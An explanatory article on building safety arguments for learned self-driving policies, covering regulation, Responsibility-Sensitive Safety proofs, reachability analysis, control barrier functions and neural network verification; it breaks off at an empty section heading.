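# Safety arguments for learned driving policies when safety cannot be written as explicit constraints

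## What a safety argument for a self-driving car must show

A safety argument for a self-driving car uses evidence and assumptions to support the claim that the car is acceptably safe in stated conditions. Manufacturers write these arguments, and authorities in the European Union examine them before approving a driverless vehicle. The most direct way to build one is to state a limit the car must never cross, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, and prove that the car stays within it. But much of careful driving is hard to state as a limit. Neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of programming by hand, also make more and more of the decisions, so there may be no written rule to inspect.

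A safety argument might claim that a certain robotaxi is acceptably safe in the centre of one city, by day, at up to 50 km/h. The evidence might include crash records, test results and a mathematical proof about the braking controller. The assumptions might be that the brakes deliver a certain deceleration and that the street map is up to date. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, call these parts claim, evidence and context, and warn that a collection of test reports is not an argument until someone shows how each report supports the claim. A safety case is the documented argument together with its evidence.

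Engineers call the conditions in the claim the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the vehicle is meant to drive itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU law on approving driverless vehicles, lists geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road among these conditions. A narrow domain makes the argument easier. The maker of a shuttle that runs only on a fixed daytime route does not have to show that the shuttle can handle a mountain pass in snow, but must show what it will do if snow falls on the route.

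### Acceptable risk

An "acceptably safe" car can still crash. At 30 km/h a car covers two metres in a quarter of a second, so no brakes can stop it in time for a child who steps out two metres ahead. Loba and colleagues add that the road is an "open context", an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time. Engineers therefore write incomplete requirements, which lead to incomplete tests. Careful development reduces the remaining risk but cannot eliminate it.

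The car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in vehicle electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, which gives engineers little to measure. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adopts the term "open signifier" for *safety*, meaning a word that different parties interpret differently without noticing. The European Commission's 2022 regulation is more definite. It treats risk as unreasonable when the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain.

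A fleet could meet one of these definitions but not the other. Suppose it kills half as many people as human drivers do, but hits wheelchair users more often. It could pass the European test because the overall risk is lower, but many people would still find the greater risk to wheelchair users unacceptable.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards added another benchmark when it approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. This is a stricter comparison than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. One of the resulting texts, a draft UN Regulation, has not yet been legally adopted. The United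 Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July, and the draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

The new rules rely a good deal on the manufacturer's own reasoning. According to the session record at GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

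### The driving task

Engineers usually divide driving into perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a cyclist ahead of the car is approaching a parked van. In perception, the car detects the cyclist and the van from camera and laser data. In prediction, it estimates that the cyclist will swing out around the van. In planning, it chooses to slow down and wait instead of overtaking, and in control, it turns that choice into brake pressure. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 expert seminar by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, uses the robotics term for this sequence, "sense-understand-decide-act".

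European law also separates driving into two levels. In the 2022 regulation, as amended by *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), operational functions control the car's motion from moment to moment, including holding the lane, keeping apart from other vehicles and reacting immediately to avoid a crash. Tactical functions plan and carry out manoeuvres, which includes deciding whether to overtake or change lanes, when to begin and how fast to go. Numerical limits suit the operational functions well, but it is harder to express in numbers whether a considerate driver would take a particular gap.

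A modular system has a separate program for each stage of driving, such as perception and planning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, find this design attractive because each module has a clear objective and engineers can interpret its failures. They criticize the connections between modules, because engineers may tune perception to score well on detection tests that have little to do with good planning, and because the planner works from a delayed, simplified summary that omits much of the sensor data.

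In an end-to-end system, engineers train the learned parts together to turn sensor data into a planned path or a control command. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system as a single neural network. Guan and colleagues point out that the term "end-to-end" can mislead. Many current end-to-end systems still contain maps of the scene, lists of objects and safety filters, which are separate components that check each proposed action and replace any that fail the check. The systems are end-to-end because training shapes their learned parts to serve the final driving plan.

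With a modular system, an engineer can argue for safety in steps, for example by showing that perception finds nearly all pedestrians within 50 metres and that the planner brakes for every pedestrian detected. An end-to-end network may also display the pedestrians it has detected, but its planned path need not depend on that display, so showing that it detects pedestrians does not show that it will brake for them.

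### How a car learns to drive

A learned policy is a decision rule, usually a neural network, trained on data. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the training objective, and an optimisation procedure sets the network's internal numbers, called weights. The policy $\pi_\theta$ takes an observation $o$ and returns an action $a$, where $\theta$ denotes the weights. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent ways of finding $\theta$ for end-to-end driving.

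Imitation learning starts from recordings of expert driving, usually human. Each recorded moment $i$ pairs what the sensors registered, $o_i$, with what the driver did, $a_i$. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training looks for the weights that make the network's actions match the driver's as closely as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Guan and colleagues describe two difficulties with this. At a junction, the same camera image can require a left or right turn depending on the destination, so researchers also gave the network the navigation command as an input. The second difficulty has been harder to solve. A small error takes the car to a position that the human drivers were rarely in. The network has few examples from such positions, so it makes a larger error and drifts further, until the car leaves its route or hits something. The training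 data for one system, ChauffeurNet, included artificially disturbed driving to give the network examples of recovery.

In reinforcement learning the policy acts, typically in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward $r_t$ at each time step $t$. Training raises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Because the policy meets the consequences of its own mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. Guan and colleagues judge the method most useful alongside imitation and not as a replacement for it.

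Imitation and reinforcement learning both still require a decision about what good driving is. Imitation takes its standard from the recorded drivers, including their bad habits. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write a reward that, for example, adds points for progress, subtracts some for harsh braking, and subtracts many more for a collision. Such a penalty does not prohibit collisions, since a policy can earn more reward overall by accepting a small chance of a large penalty in return for steady progress.

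Human drivers rarely need every decision spelled out. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London, a goal that leaves nearly every decision along the way to the driver. When a machine drives, it must make those decisions itself, and a network may make one badly without any malfunction. The European Commission's regulation allows for this by separating functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers hazards that arise when every component is working, such as a missed detection, fog or another road user's foreseeable error.

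### What a constraint is

A constraint is a condition on measurable quantities, fixed in advance, that the vehicle must never violate. Let $x$ be the state of the traffic scene, a list of numbers such as the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. An engineer picks a function $h$ and allows only the states in the set

$$C = \{x : h(x) \ge 0\}$$

The car satisfies the constraint if $x$ stays in $C$ at every moment of the drive. For the distance to the car ahead, one choice is

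$$h(x) = d - \tau v$$

where $d$ is the gap in metres, $v$ the car's own speed in metres per second and $\tau$ a time, say two seconds. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the car needs a gap of 40 metres. With 45 metres $h$ is 5 and the state is allowed; with 35 metres it is −5 and the state is forbidden. Several constraints combine easily, because requiring all of $h_1, \dots, h_m$ to be non-negative is the same as requiring their minimum to be.

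European law already has a rule of roughly this form. The European Commission's 2026 amendment requires a car that parks itself to "always maintain a safe distance" from other road users and objects. It leaves the manufacturer to specify that distance in metres, even for a car moving at no more than 30 km/h in a car park.

A constraint needs assumptions, for example that the sensors measure $d$ to within half a metre and that the tyres grip as they do on dry asphalt. A specification is the full set of constraints and assumptions that engineers check a system against.

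Other requirements are harder to write in this form. When there is debris on a California freeway, highway patrol officers may run a traffic break, slowing and holding all traffic behind their patrol cars until the road is clear (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*). A driver should recognise this and stay back. In November 2026 a driverless Waymo tried to get past one, and state officials mentioned the incident when they announced a ban on the company's cars on freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

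A constraint for traffic breaks is easy to write but hard to apply, because the car must first recognize that a break is happening. The constraint adds to $x$ a variable $b$ that equals 1 during a traffic break, and requires the car to stay behind the patrol cars whenever $b = 1$. No sensor measures $b$. A patrol car with its lights on may be holding back traffic, hurrying to a crash or pulling over a single driver, and people tell these apart by working out what the officers are trying to do.

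The distance rule has the same problem to a lesser degree. A laser can measure the range to a surface, but software, often a neural network, has to decide whether the surface belongs to a car in the same lane. Troubitsyna and colleagues call the general problem open because there is no established way to map between the pixels a network receives and the things safety requirements refer to, such as pedestrians.

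### Three questions about any constraint

In engineering, verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification and the system built to it deliver what was wanted. A safety argument that rests on a constraint therefore raises three questions, each of which needs its own answer.

A safety argument must show that the constraint is the right one. A car could keep its two-second gap and still run over a cyclist coming from the side, because $h$ accounts only for the vehicle ahead. Checking the car against the formula would not expose this omission, so someone has to compare the formula with what people want from a driver.

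The argument must show mathematically that the controller satisfies the constraint, but even a well-engineered controller can violate it. If another driver cuts in 15 metres ahead at 72 km/h, $h$ drops to −25 at once, whatever the controller does. A proof must therefore either assume that nobody cuts in so closely or use a constraint that allows time to restore the gap. With a learned policy, the size of the network is a further obstacle to proof. Participants in a seminar reported by Troubitsyna and colleagues thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, though they knew of successful formal verification of decision-making and path-planning components.

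A safety argument must show that its assumptions hold on the road. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, a following car travelling at 72 km/h on dry asphalt needs 35 metres to stop, given half a second's delay and braking at 8 m/s², so a 40-metre gap is enough. On ice, where it brakes at only 2 m/s², it needs 110 metres. The proof that the gap is enough is still valid, but it doesn't apply on ice because it assumes the braking of a dry road. Formal methods, in the seminar's words, give "not an 'absolute' but rather a context-dependent proof", and for a car the context is whatever the street contains.

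Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, compare the assurance of AI-based systems with that of conventional safety-critical ones and find gaps. They propose several extensions of the usual methods, but expect that even combined these may only partly close the gaps. Developers and researchers offer several kinds of argument. A proof shows that a controller never leaves the allowed set, provided that the assumptions hold. A safety filter extends such a guarantee to a learned policy by overriding actions that would break the constraint. Where nobody can write the constraint down, a network can learn what counts as dangerous from examples and human ratings. Crash statistics provide an estimate of a fleet's safety from the miles it has already driven. Simulation exposes the policy to dangerous situations that are too rare or too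 risky to wait for on public roads. The car's behaviour in a given situation can also be compared with that of a reference driver, a model of how an attentive and competent person would respond. A safety case combines all these kinds of evidence to support a single claim about one vehicle and one use.

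## Proving that a controller keeps a stated constraint

In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that engineers could prove theorems about (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). The rules start from common sense. A driver shouldn't run into the car in front or cut in recklessly, should brake for someone who wrongly takes the right of way, should take care where the view is poor, and should avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. RSS turns each rule into conditions on positions, speeds and accelerations. The rule about the car in front is the simplest, and the proofs for the others follow the same pattern.

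### The minimum following distance

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and neither ever reverses. The leading car may suddenly brake hard. The following car needs a moment to react, and in the worst case it speeds up during that moment. The gap has to be long enough for the following car to stop without hitting the leading car even then.

Let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car, $v_f$ the speed of the front car and $\rho$ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates by at most $a$, and afterwards it brakes by at least $b$. The front car never brakes harder than $B$. While reacting, the rear car covers up to $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Braking from that speed takes a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b$. The front car meanwhile travels at least $v_f^2/2B$ before it stops, so the rear car needs a gap of

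$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B} \,\right]_+$$

where the subscript means that a negative result counts as zero.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, which is enough because RSS takes $b$ to be smaller than $B$. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both are at rest. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end.

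Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If an engineer counts on the rear car braking at 4 m/s², the required gap is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres, which is slightly more than two seconds of travel. If the engineer counts on 6 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25, or about 24 metres. That is 1.2 seconds, which many passengers would find uncomfortable. Both gaps follow from the same theorem, but the theorem doesn't determine $b$, and much of the judgement about safety goes into choosing it.

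### From one safe moment to the whole drive

RSS also defines a "proper response" for when the gap falls below $d_{\min}$. The rear car may accelerate at no more than $a$ during its response time, and must then brake at a rate of at least $b$ until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before setting off.

The proof that such a car never hits the one in front uses induction, carrying safety from one moment to the next. The car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap never shrinks to $d_{\min}$, the cars can't collide. Otherwise, there is a first instant when it does. The rear car then has just enough room for the worst case in the formula, and the proper response is at least as cautious as the driving the formula assumed, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops before hitting the car ahead. If it stops, it waits until the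 gap is safe again. The same reasoning then applies to the rest of the trip, however long it lasts.

This argument doesn't directly cover a driver who cuts in 15 metres ahead, because the gap never shrinks through $d_{\min}$. RSS handles this case by defining a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. It calculates the safe sideways distance in much the same way as the lengthwise one, by assuming that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then straighten up. The driver who cuts in was already too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when the sideways distance becomes too small, and that driver must stop moving across. The car behind must still brake or swerve if it can do so without causing another crash. If it can't, the cars may collide without contradicting the theorem.

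Other researchers have since had computers check proofs of this kind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS in differential dynamic logic, a formal language that describes a control program together with the physics of what it controls. The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ is true in every state the program $\alpha$ can reach. If $\alpha$ stands for a car's controller and motion, and $P$ for "the cars have not collided", a proof of $[\alpha]P$ rules out a collision in the model. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends RSS-style proofs to control strategies at intersections, and reports that in experiments the resulting rule was safe without being overly cautious.

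### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values in the formula, because more cautious values make driving safer but less practical. If the formula assumed that the car ahead could stop instantly, the required distance would rise from 43 metres to 68, and a car would have to treat all traffic ahead as parked. All vehicles must also use the same values. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, in the documentation for an open-source RSS library, explains that a car planning to accelerate gently must still use the general acceleration limit in its checks, because other vehicles have no information about its plans.

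Standard 2846 from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) addresses part of this problem. According to an overview by IEEE (2022), the standard lists common situations, such as following another road user or approaching a junction with a blocked view, and names the quantities for which a designer must assume limits in each. When a car follows another, the designer must assume how hard the leader could brake at most. When a car drives alongside a cyclist, the assumptions must include a maximum sideways speed. The limits should cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as technically possible and with "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

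The designer chooses the values of these limits, and the standard sets no threshold for passing in a given situation. A companion document, IEEE 3321, recommends ways to choose the values, and a 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. Regulators had supplied very few values when IEEE wrote its overview. One came from Germany, where a self-driving car may assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using 10 m/s² instead of 8 increases the two following distances from 43 to 48 metres and from 24 to 29 metres.

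Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal tried to get the limits from observation in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023). They used almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, and took the most extreme value in each situation as the limit. In 328 cases of a car driving behind another vehicle, the hardest braking by the leader was about 2 m/s². If a designer adopted that limit and kept the other values above, with 4 m/s² for the car's own brakes, the car could follow at 72 km/h with a gap of little more than two metres. The limit is meant to cover emergency stops, and three hours of campus traffic may not contain any.

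### Blame instead of collision

A car surrounded by traffic in the middle lane of a busy motorway may be unable to avoid a crash if a neighbouring car steers into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the only way to rule out such situations is to keep the car parked. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model therefore offers a weaker guarantee, that a car following its rules will never cause a crash. They also prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules, a result they call "utopia".

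"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Drivers can't prepare for everything that others might physically do, so they rely on reasonable assumptions about the worst case, which RSS makes explicit. Under RSS, a car is responsible for a crash if it failed to make its proper response.

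The rules can also allow a crash for which nobody involved is responsible. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the leader swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car. Even with brakes that deliver 10 m/s², the follower needs 45 metres to stop, more than many drivers leave on a motorway. RSS allows the follower to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front. If that assumption is false, the follower must brake and swerve if it can, but it may still hit the stationary car despite having obeyed every rule. The leader broke the rule on safe distance but is not involved in the collision.

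### Computing where other road users could go

RSS sets rules for a type of situation in advance, whereas reachability analysis checks each manoeuvre while the car is driving. It does this by computing every position other road users could reach in the next few seconds. Althoff and Dolan (2014) tested the method in drives at Carnegie Mellon University, in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*.

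The computer starts from the measured positions and speeds of the other road users, with a margin for measurement error, and from limits on how they can accelerate. Suppose a car 40 metres ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will be between 51 and 56.5 metres from the controlled car's starting point, and after two seconds between 54 and 76. The computer does the same calculation in two dimensions for every nearby road user. It then checks whether the space the controlled car might occupy overlaps any of these regions at the same moment. If not, the manoeuvre is safe for every behaviour within the limits.

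In the example, the stretch of road that the other car might occupy grew from 5.5 to 22 metres in one second. After a few more seconds, such regions can fill the whole road and leave the self-driving car nowhere to go. Researchers shrink the regions by excluding movements that would break traffic rules. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) does this for a road with a no-passing sign. Deleting only the forbidden parts of a region keeps some places that another car could reach only by breaking the rule first. The paper's method removes those places too, which gives the self-driving car more room.

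The car also needs something to do when a check fails. In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), each plan is a short stretch of intended driving followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state. The car adopts a new plan only after checking both parts. If it can't find one that passes, it carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre from the previous plan, which it has already checked. A gentle fail-safe manoeuvre is more comfortable but takes longer, so the computer has to look further ahead, where the regions are larger, and the car drives more cautiously as a result.

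Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue for checking plans while the car is driving because there are too many traffic situations to verify beforehand. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car causes no accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. This is close to the aim of RSS. According to Pek, earlier systems of this type were too slow for planners that update 20 times a second or more and could not guarantee safety indefinitely, and many had no alternative when a plan failed.

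### Control barrier functions

A third method works directly with the function $h$ from the previous section, which is zero or positive in every allowed state. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in the allowed set if $h$ is never falling at the moment it reaches zero. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe a condition that applies earlier, throughout the allowed set:

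$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The maximum rate at which the car may approach the limit falls as the car gets closer to it. If every state has an available control action that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

For the two-second rule, $h = d - 2v$, we can choose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. If a car doing 20 m/s is 45 metres behind one doing 15 m/s, $h$ is 5 and may fall by at most 2.5 per second. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, so without braking $h$ would fall by 5 per second. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 2, so the car must brake by at least 1.25 m/s².

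Engineers can use the condition to build a safety filter. If $u_0$ is the acceleration that some other controller proposes, the filter chooses the closest acceleration $u$ that is allowed:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

In the example, it would leave unchanged a proposal to brake at 2 m/s², but replace a proposal to accelerate with braking at 1.25 m/s². Ames and colleagues also show that the condition pulls the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside the allowed set, which a condition applied only at the boundary does not do.

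### What the proofs assume

These methods all support a safety argument with the same premises. The argument assumes that a vehicle that keeps the constraint is safe, that the vehicle moves as the mathematical model predicts, that other road users stay within the assumed limits, and that the vehicle perceives them correctly. It also assumes that there is always an action that keeps the constraint and that the controller takes it. The theorem shows only that the vehicle is safe if all these premises are true, and an engineer has to defend the premises by other means.

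Keeping the constraint may not be enough to drive safely. Under RSS, a car with a green light can pass a pedestrian waiting at a crossing without slowing down, because the car has priority. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible. Many drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a small child holding a ball. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, describes the approach as less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into checkable conditions. Those conditions can leave out some of what a careful driver does.

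The model of the car's motion is easier to test, since engineers can measure braking on different surfaces, but errors in it can still have a large effect. If wet leaves reduce the car's braking from the assumed 4 m/s² to 3, the required gap in the earlier example grows from 43 metres to 62. Attempting a proof can at least reveal such dependencies. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) proved the safety of several versions of a controller for driving within a lane. In doing so, they identified the assumptions that safety depended on, and used them to refine the requirements and help define the conditions in which the car may drive.

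Assumptions about other people are harder to get right. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) considers two extremes. A designer who assumes that everyone nearby is trying to hit the car can prove almost nothing, because in dense traffic the car would probably crash every few seconds. Assuming that everyone obeys the rules perfectly makes proofs easy but of little use on a real street. Any practical assumption lies somewhere between, and some drivers will violate it. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* splits the safety claim into a lemma that holds if the others comply and an assumption that they do, and acknowledges that the assumption may be false. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks manoeuvres suggested by a language model, guarantees freedom from collision only for behaviour consistent with its traffic rules and modelling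 assumptions.

The formulas also need correct inputs. If the car ahead is doing 15 m/s and the sensors report 20, the controller will keep a gap of 43 metres when it needs 54. IEEE's standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address perception statistically. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, and calculate that validating them would then take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This reduction depends on the subsystems failing independently, and heavy fog may cause several kinds of sensor to fail at once.

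There may be no available action that satisfies the barrier condition. If the slower car in the barrier example were stationary, the condition would require braking at 8.75 m/s², but the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s². It could still stop in 25 metres, well before the obstacle 45 metres away, but it couldn't keep its two-second gap while doing so. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) addresses this problem for cruise control when the control limits change over time. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) describes cases in which a chosen $h$ isn't a control barrier function, and the designer has to use a different safe set.

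RSS avoids the problem by leaving out certain duties. A driver being tailgated might reasonably speed up a little, and some people would want a rule requiring it, but RSS omits that rule because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front. Each car ahead therefore only sets an upper limit on acceleration, and the proof is possible because a car that keeps to the lowest limit satisfies them all.

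### "Provable safety modulo assumptions"

In 2024 the AI safety researcher David Manheim used RSS to argue that proofs can be useful in the physical world. In a post on the forum LessWrong, now titled *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, he proposes building the case in layers. Engineers would start with a small operating-system core proved free of certain faults, then estimate the sensors' failure rates with ordinary reliability methods. Simple code that enforces RSS would restrict what the neural network driving the car can do, so the network might still drive badly, but only within proven limits.

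Manheim claimed only that such a car would not cause crashes. He argued that people call a defensive driver safe even though someone else might still hit that driver, and that it makes no sense to ask more of a machine. He also argued that engineers should not put off a problem they can solve because a harder one remains. Programmers fix known security holes even though a criminal could still trick an employee into revealing a password.

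The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied that this approach works well for known hazards, but he worried about unknown ones. A perception system has to detect when an input is unlike anything in its training data, so that the car can slow down. This depends on how the network represents its inputs, and Dietterich believed that nobody could guarantee that the representation separates novel inputs from familiar ones. He added that the car must also predict the behavior of toddlers, kangaroos and people riding devices that were not on the market when engineers trained it. He concluded that safety "in an open world cannot be proved", and that it also has to be maintained through budget cuts and staff turnover after the car goes on sale. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", with progress measured by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed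 that safety in an open world can't be proved in general, kept his narrower claim, and changed the title of the post.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more strongly. The post had originally said that if everyone followed the rules, cars would only "have" accidents when their sensors were wrong. Habryka called this plainly false, since a road can be slippery or the software can misread its layout. He also complained that RSS ignored pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the 2017 paper does cover them, and Habryka agreed but called the treatment cursory. Habryka argued that RSS proves only that no crash happens in a toy world, and that the main question is whether the result carries over to a real street. He said a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly if its assumptions about pedestrians were wrong. Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and replied that a safe car has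 to drive responsibly but can't be expected to cope with every kind of human misbehaviour.

The pedestrian rules in the 2017 paper lend some support to Habryka's point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must be able to stay outside a circle of radius 50 centimetres around a person standing in a residential street. They assume that the person accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows to a stop. A child running after a ball may not notice the car and will not stop after half a metre. Manheim could answer that the paper also requires cars to yield to pedestrians in such streets and that regulators could choose a larger circle. They could, but the safety would then come from their knowledge of children, and the theorem would be a way to apply that knowledge.

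Two other commenters raised problems that Manheim did not fully resolve. One doubted that the box around the network could work, because rules strict enough to prove safe might leave the car unable to drive well. Manheim thought this was the hardest part of the proposal, though he expected the code for RSS would mostly need to restrict speed. The other asked who causes a crash on an icy road that the city failed to salt. Engineers can define responsibility in a model, but courts and the public may assign it differently.

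The participants were to some extent defending different claims. A proof about blame concerns the car's conduct, and Manheim is right that engineers can prove useful things about that. The European test of unreasonable risk concerns outcomes, and a crash counts no matter who caused it. A fleet of cars that were never at fault could therefore fail the test if other drivers hit them often enough.

In 2017, Mobileye's researchers dismissed accumulated mileage as a way to validate safety. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) now requires both that a self-driving system go at least as long between failures as human statistics indicate and that it eliminate unreasonable risk. The company must also be open about which risks it considers unreasonable. In May 2026, Mobileye announced on its *AV Safety* page that TÜV SÜD, a German testing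 and certification company, had certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that drive themselves without human supervision within a defined domain.

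## Applying stated constraints to a learned policy

The proofs in the previous section apply to controllers whose rules an engineer wrote down. A neural network has no such rules, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it will brake in time. Engineers can apply a proved constraint to the network either by verifying that it never chooses a forbidden action or by putting a safety filter between the unverified network and the car's controls.

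### Verifying the network itself

To verify a network, an engineer states a condition on its inputs and a condition that its outputs must then meet. For example, the network might have to brake whenever the gap is 10 to 15 metres and closing at 5 to 8 m/s. These ranges contain infinitely many inputs, so tests can't cover them all. A verifier instead calculates limits on what the network could output anywhere in these ranges.

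The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. Take a toy network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two neurons $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, and the output $y = a + b$. Suppose an engineer wants to show that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so adding the limits gives only $y \le 2$. This bound is too loose because no input can make both neurons reach 1 together. The verifier can tighten it by splitting the range at zero. On each half, one neuron is 0 and the other is at most 1, so $y \le 1$. The verifier can also bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a single number. Here $a \le (1+x)/2$ and $b \le (1-x)/2$, and adding the two gives $y \le 1$ without splitting the range.

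The winning tool in a 2025 competition combines both techniques (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). When its bounds are too loose, it keeps splitting the problem into smaller pieces until it has proved the requirement for every piece, found an input that breaks it, or run out of time. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

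Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used verification on a network that drives a car along a simulated single-lane highway. The network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The researchers first proved, in differential dynamic logic, that a car whose every decision meets a certain condition never hits the one in front, however long the trip. This let them check the network one decision at a time. If $I$ is the set of states from which braking would still prevent a crash, and $M$ is the condition on the chosen action, the network is safe if

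$$x \in I \;\Rightarrow\; M(x, \pi_\theta(x))$$

for every state $x$.

The network failed this check. In 3.6 hours the verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose an unsafe action. The researchers started simulated drives from representative states in these regions and found 538 crashes behind a car that drove normally, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 behind a car that braked hard. They blamed the training simulator, where leading cars rarely made emergency stops and the controlled car's brakes always worked at full strength, although the written specification allowed for weaker ones.

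They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, in traffic where cars often braked hard. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a braking car. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and drives that started from them produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking car. In about 200 cases the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop, even though the proof rules this out. The researchers traced this to the simulator's coarse time steps, but nearly all the network's own crashes remained when they made the steps finer. The counts show that 1,000 test drives without a crash can miss many unsafe situations, but they don't measure how often the network would crash in real traffic, because the verifier gives rare and common states equal weight.

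The study also revealed that "brake" meant different things in the specification and the simulator. The specification assumed that braking always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's original configuration it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, so a car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would speed up to 15. For their proof to apply, Prebet and colleagues had to train networks that controlled the brakes directly.

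### Why this does not extend to camera images

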